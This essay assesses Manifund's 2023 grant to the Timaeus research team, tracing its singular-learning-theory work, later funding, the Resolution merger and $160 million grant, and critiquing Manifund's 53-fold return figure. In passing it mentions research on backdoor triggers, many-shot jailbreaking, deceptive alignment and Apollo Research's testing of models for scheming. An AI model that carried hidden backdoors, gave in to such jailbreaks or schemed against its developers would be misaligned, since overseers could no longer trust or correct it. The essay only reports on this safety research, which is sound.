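
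The team didn't build a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. It had planned to look for signs of them in LLC estimates on different datasets. Other researchers independently completed a similar project using the Bayesian influence function, a closely related tool that estimates how training examples affect a model's behaviour. Hoogland reports that their project worked.

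The team also never did the study of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them. The team did look at related questions in another paper, *Elicitation without Backpropagation*.

The other two lines of research turned into different projects. The work on evaluating models by their internal structure became "singular psychometrics", a project meant to distinguish models that had memorised a benchmark from models that could actually do the task. In early 2025 Hoogland expected to finish it by the end of March. The team never published it, partly because other researchers had taken up some of the key ideas. Some of what remained went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which the UK AI Security Institute funded. The work on simplicity and deceptive alignment led to a position paper, *You Are What You Eat*,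 and continues in *Patterning*, a 2026 conference paper aimed at biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

This record is fairly normal for exploratory research that raised so little of its budget, but poor for a project pitched in its title as addressing "immediate" safety concerns.

### Has any of it reached frontier models?

The tools have improved a lot since 2023. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, from late 2024, Hoogland told Filan about a "refined" LLC, which researchers can use to measure one part of a network at a time or to see how complexity changes with the data. In a two-layer language model, the LLCs of attention heads (components that move information between words) changed differently over training when the heads had different jobs. When the team switched to data heavy in computer code, one induction head stood out from the other,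 and further analysis showed that it specialised in syntax and punctuation.

In the same work, the team found a new circuit that helps the model close nested brackets and quotation marks in the right order. They first suspected it when the refined LLC suggested that information was moving from the first layer to the second, and they confirmed it by disabling heads and watching what failed. This partly answers the 2023 worry that each transition might involve the whole network. Hoogland acknowledged that other techniques could probably sort the heads as well.

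By early 2025 Timaeus had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters, up from 3 million in the transformer study. Other work has adopted the measure too, including *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses it as the main tool for following how small transformers learn to sort.

Changing how companies build AI is a much higher standard to meet. The 2023 team gave itself two years to produce concrete alignment techniques. By that deadline it had new ways to measure networks, which don't by themselves make networks safer. Hoogland told Filan in 2024 that he hoped to hand techniques to the labs "at some future date". The backdoor result and *Patterning* are closer to practical use, but in his August 2026 close-out Hoogland doesn't name any frontier developer that trains or checks its models with them.

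## How much of Timaeus's rise can the grant claim?

Timaeus launched in October 2023, about two months after the first regrants, and soon received its next grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Manifund has published two figures for that grant. Richardson gives $500,000 and Manifund (2026) gives $455,000. The lower figure is right if it includes a $29,400 award made through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. SFF (2023) lists that award and $426,000 through its own process, which makes $455,400. Both awards were funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

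By mid-2024 Timaeus had 6.5 full-time staff and had raised $800,000 since October 2023, some of it from two other AI safety funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF. Coefficient Giving later made much larger grants, which Manifund reports as $2 million and $1.5 million, both in 2025. The smaller one is presumably the $1,557,000 that Good Ventures' public grant record, *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), dates to January 2025 and splits into two awards.

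| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 |
| Mid-2024 | Gleave and others, through Manifund | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | about $3.5 million |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

The table leaves out several grants whose size or date is less clear, including later money from SFF and the UK AI Security Institute. The last row differs from the others because the money went to a new organisation that Timaeus had only partly created.

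### The merger

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, a method Watanabe's theory relies on for rewriting a singular geometric object in a smooth form.

Resolution named seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme. The other four came from Timaeus: Hoogland, van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Murfet, who had given up a tenured post. Gietelink Oldenziel, the fourth member of the 2023 team, isn't on the list.

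The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want principled reasons to expect that it will stay aligned in situations nobody can test. They don't know of any single approach likely to provide this, so they will pursue several at once and automate as much of the research as they can. SLT belongs to one of five areas they have listed. Another is scalable oversight, Irving's speciality, which is the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The founders expect the two to complement each other. SLT might show when to intervene in training, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for.

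Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet," according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

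### Was Manifund's money first?

Kidd's comment from autumn 2023 raises a doubt about this, because he named Lightspeed alongside Manifund as a funder that was readier than the rest. Lightspeed also aimed to be fast, and habryka (2023) told applicants in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* that they could get an answer within 14 days or, failing that, by around the start of August. Hoogland's team had applied by the time it posted on Manifund, so an answer was due at about the time Hubinger's money came in.

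Lightspeed paid its grants in two tranches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists nothing for Timaeus in the first and $29,400 in the second. The list doesn't date the second tranche, though Lightspeed settled its amounts before SFF did. Kidd was right that Lightspeed was willing, but it gave about a fifth of what the regrantors gave, and apparently later.

SFF gave the organisers of the SLT summit a $20,000 "speculation grant", an advance that it makes before a funding round has finished. The date isn't public, so this grant may have come before Manifund's. Hoogland describes Manifund's grant as the first funding the team received *for research*, which is true whichever came first.

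Manifund was first, but another funder might have supported the team without it. Lightspeed's first tranche included $31,900 for a project listed as "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", apparently the work of Liam Carroll, who later joined Timaeus. Someone at Lightspeed therefore thought the subject was worth funding that summer, and might have offered Hoogland's team more if Manifund had offered nothing. But Lightspeed and SFF were both spending mainly Tallinn's money, so without the regrantors, the team's prospects in 2023 would have depended heavily on one donor.

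### How much time did it save?

Hoogland told Manifund that the early money "meant that we could start months earlier than we otherwise would have." Nobody has checked this independently, and he had reason to be generous to a platform where he had raised money twice. But his claim fits the dates, since SFF's grant came later in the autumn and the team would probably have waited two to four months for it. The one-week hiring deadline that Kidd mentioned also supports his claim.

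The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. Timaeus's $800,000 covered the fifteen months from October 2023 to January 2025, or about $53,000 a month. Three months of work at that rate cost $160,000, a little more than the grant. If the later milestones would have come on the same dates without the grant, it brought forward only roughly that much work. If the grant made everything happen three months sooner, including the merger, the gain is three months of work at Resolution's size. If the $160 million lasts four years, three months of it would be $10 million, and a 20% share for Timaeus would be $2 million. These are rough estimates, and none of them is Manifund's.

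The low estimate looks more realistic. Resolution explained its timing by the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and by frontier models' recent progress in mathematical research. Coefficient Giving had also streamlined its grantmaking that spring. A later start for Timaeus in 2023 would have changed none of this. But it could have left Timaeus with fewer papers and a weaker team when the chance to merge came, and that effect is much harder to estimate.

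Manifund makes a bolder argument for speed. It cites the AI 2040 forecast, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. Manifund reasons that if three months can matter that much, starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. That follows only if the project keeps its three-month lead until the critical period, but a lead gained in 2023 could easily have disappeared by then. The more general case for early funding is stronger. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

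### Did public backing win the later grants?

Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the public nature of the regrants played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others, because other funders could see who supported the team and why. Just before quoting him, Richardson concludes more cautiously that the team would probably have got the other funding anyway, though this wasn't guaranteed.

The team had applied to SFF before any regrantor paid, so Manifund didn't prompt the application, but it could still have affected SFF's decision. SFF's six recommenders each estimated how valuable it would be to fund each applicant, and the process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone finds acceptable. One recommender who respected Hubinger's judgment could therefore have made a large difference. This is a guess, because SFF doesn't publish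 its recommenders' reasons for individual grants.

Richardson describes another regrant where the effect is easy to trace. Gavin Leech wanted to update his survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors gave him $9,000. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then learned of the proposal from a Manifund forum post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. For Timaeus, the only documented case of one funder following another is Kidd following Hubinger.

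The argument is weaker for the Coefficient Giving money. By January 2025 Timaeus had published papers and employed a team, so a funder could judge its work instead of relying on what four people thought of its prospects in 2023.

### The 53-fold return

Manifund argues for the grant by asking what would have happened if Timaeus had been a startup. The idea comes from impact markets, in which people would buy shares in the credit for a charitable project and sell them at a profit if the project did well. Nobody traded such shares in Timaeus, so the calculation is hypothetical.

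Manifund's calculation credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million grant, or $32 million. Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but it chose the lower share in case Irving deserves much of the credit. Dividing the $32 million by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 (apparently the project's full total on Manifund plus SFF's $455,000) gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting to date.

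Manifund's stated assumptions are that each year's donations form one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same share of itself, f, every year. If donors paid $599,700 for that share in 2023 and $32 million in 2026, the value of the whole project rose from $599,700/f to $32 million/f. The f cancels in the ratio, so the value has grown 53 times.

But later funding rounds dilute an early donor's stake, so its value grows more slowly than the project's. Someone with 10% of a company has only 8% after it issues new shares that give newcomers 20%. Timaeus would have had three more rounds after 2023, so if each sold a fraction f to newcomers, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million × (1 − f)³. Manifund leaves out this dilution. The table below includes it, along with different figures for the grant and for Timaeus's share of the credit. Of these figures, Manifund published only the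 $7.6 million. The other results are a check on its calculation.

| Value of the $143,000 stake | No dilution | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of $160 million | $7.6m | $5.6m | $3.9m | $2.6m |
| 20% of the $108 million base | $5.15m | $3.8m | $2.6m | $1.8m |
| 50% of $160 million | $19.1m | $13.9m | $9.8m | $6.5m |

If the grant gets 20% of the credit, as Manifund itself estimates, selling a fifth of the project each year cuts the return from 53 times to 27 times. The stake is then worth less than the $5.2 million it was supposed to repay. The payback claim holds only if the share sold each year (f) is below about 12%. If Resolution never receives the conditional $52 million, the claim fails narrowly even without dilution. A return of 27 times would still be excellent, so dilution weakens the payback claim more than the general impression that the grant was a very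 good bet.

The division of credit matters even more than dilution and is largely a matter of opinion. Giving Timaeus half of Resolution makes the stake worth $19.1 million before dilution. With f at 20%, the regrants pay for the whole programme if Timaeus deserves at least 27% of the credit. Having four of the seven founders is an argument for giving Timaeus a high share. Coefficient Giving, though, describes the recipient as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and doesn't mention Timaeus. The description is only a passing one, but it gives no reason to go above 20%.

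Manifund treats 2023 as a single round, so its formula gives every donor that year the same return. SFF's $455,400 also becomes about $24 million, a 53-fold increase, although it arrived after the regrants. Manifund argues in its post that the timing of a donation can matter more than its target, but the formula gives the regrantors no extra credit for donating first.

### Investors and donors

Venture capitalists' shares pay out even if other investors would have bought them instead. But a donor who wants to know how much good she did has to ask what would have happened without her grant, and the 53-fold figure doesn't address that. If Richardson is right that the later money would probably have come anyway, the regrantors didn't cause most of the $7.6 million.

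One reader of Manifund's post proposed a more modest arrangement, in which a small, fast funder would pay first and a large funder that later backed the same project would reimburse the small one. This would discourage what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. SFF already does something similar when it deducts a speculation grant from the final award. Under such a rule, Manifund would have recovered its $143,000 and could have granted it again. If the grant mainly saved the team a few months, repayment would reflect its value more closely than a stake in Resolution would.

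A grant also doesn't measure success as a share price can, because it's money that someone has yet to spend. If all of Resolution's approaches fail, the $160 million will have been a very large cost. Coefficient Giving says its goal isn't to move money, and it treats the sums only as a proxy for the opportunities it finds. It committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much, so part of the 53-fold return reflects a funding boom that benefited many organisations. A crude adjustment, dividing by six, would leave a return of about nine times.

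Manifund has a reasonable answer to part of this. In its appeal for the 2026 regranting programme, Manifund (2026) argues that a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI may soon flow into AI safety, and that there aren't enough good opportunities to absorb it. Coefficient Giving similarly says that its main constraint is staff time. Helping to create an organisation that can use $160 million well is more valuable when money is plentiful than when it is scarce, but it's too early to know whether Timaeus can use that much well.

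### One success among 201 projects

Manifund chose Timaeus as its example after learning how well it had done. By mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects. With that many grants, at least one was likely to look spectacular. For its list of best regrants, Manifund also asked an AI tool to rank the grants in retrospect, and used six of the tool's top eight.

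Manifund replies that giving is "hits-based", meaning that, as in venture capital, a few large successes can justify a programme in which most grants achieve little. That's fair, and the payback calculation applies the idea properly by setting one success against the cost of every regrant, including the failures. But one success of this size in 201 projects is very little evidence of how often regrantors will find another, which matters because donors in 2026 were being asked to fund future regrants.

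Manifund was raising money when it published both reviews. In his 2025 post, Richardson invites readers to fund that year's programme. In the 2026 appeal, which repeats the $7.6 million figure, Manifund asks for at least $2 million and ideally $5 million, with 5% going to its own running costs. Richardson was more candid than he had to be, calling his opinions low-confidence and discussing three regrants that he thought had been poor fits for the programme. The 2026 appeal presents only successes, though it ranks some lower than others.

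One of those is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Regrantors gave it $335,000 between August and December 2023. Manifund finds this less exciting than some other successes because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and it estimates a return of about ten times. Lightspeed's first tranche also favored Apollo, with $239,500 for it and nothing for Timaeus. Timaeus was more neglected, so each dollar it received probably made more difference.

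Yet Apollo has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, which influences frontier AI more directly than anything Timaeus had reported by its August 2026 close-out. Manifund's measure puts Timaeus far ahead because it counts growth in funding, not what an organisation did with the money.

Some much smaller regrants have a clearer claim to have changed events. In October 2023, Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, to pay for five weeks of research. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Without the grant, Long would have spent those five weeks applying for jobs, whereas Hoogland's team had already applied to two other funders, both of which eventually paid.
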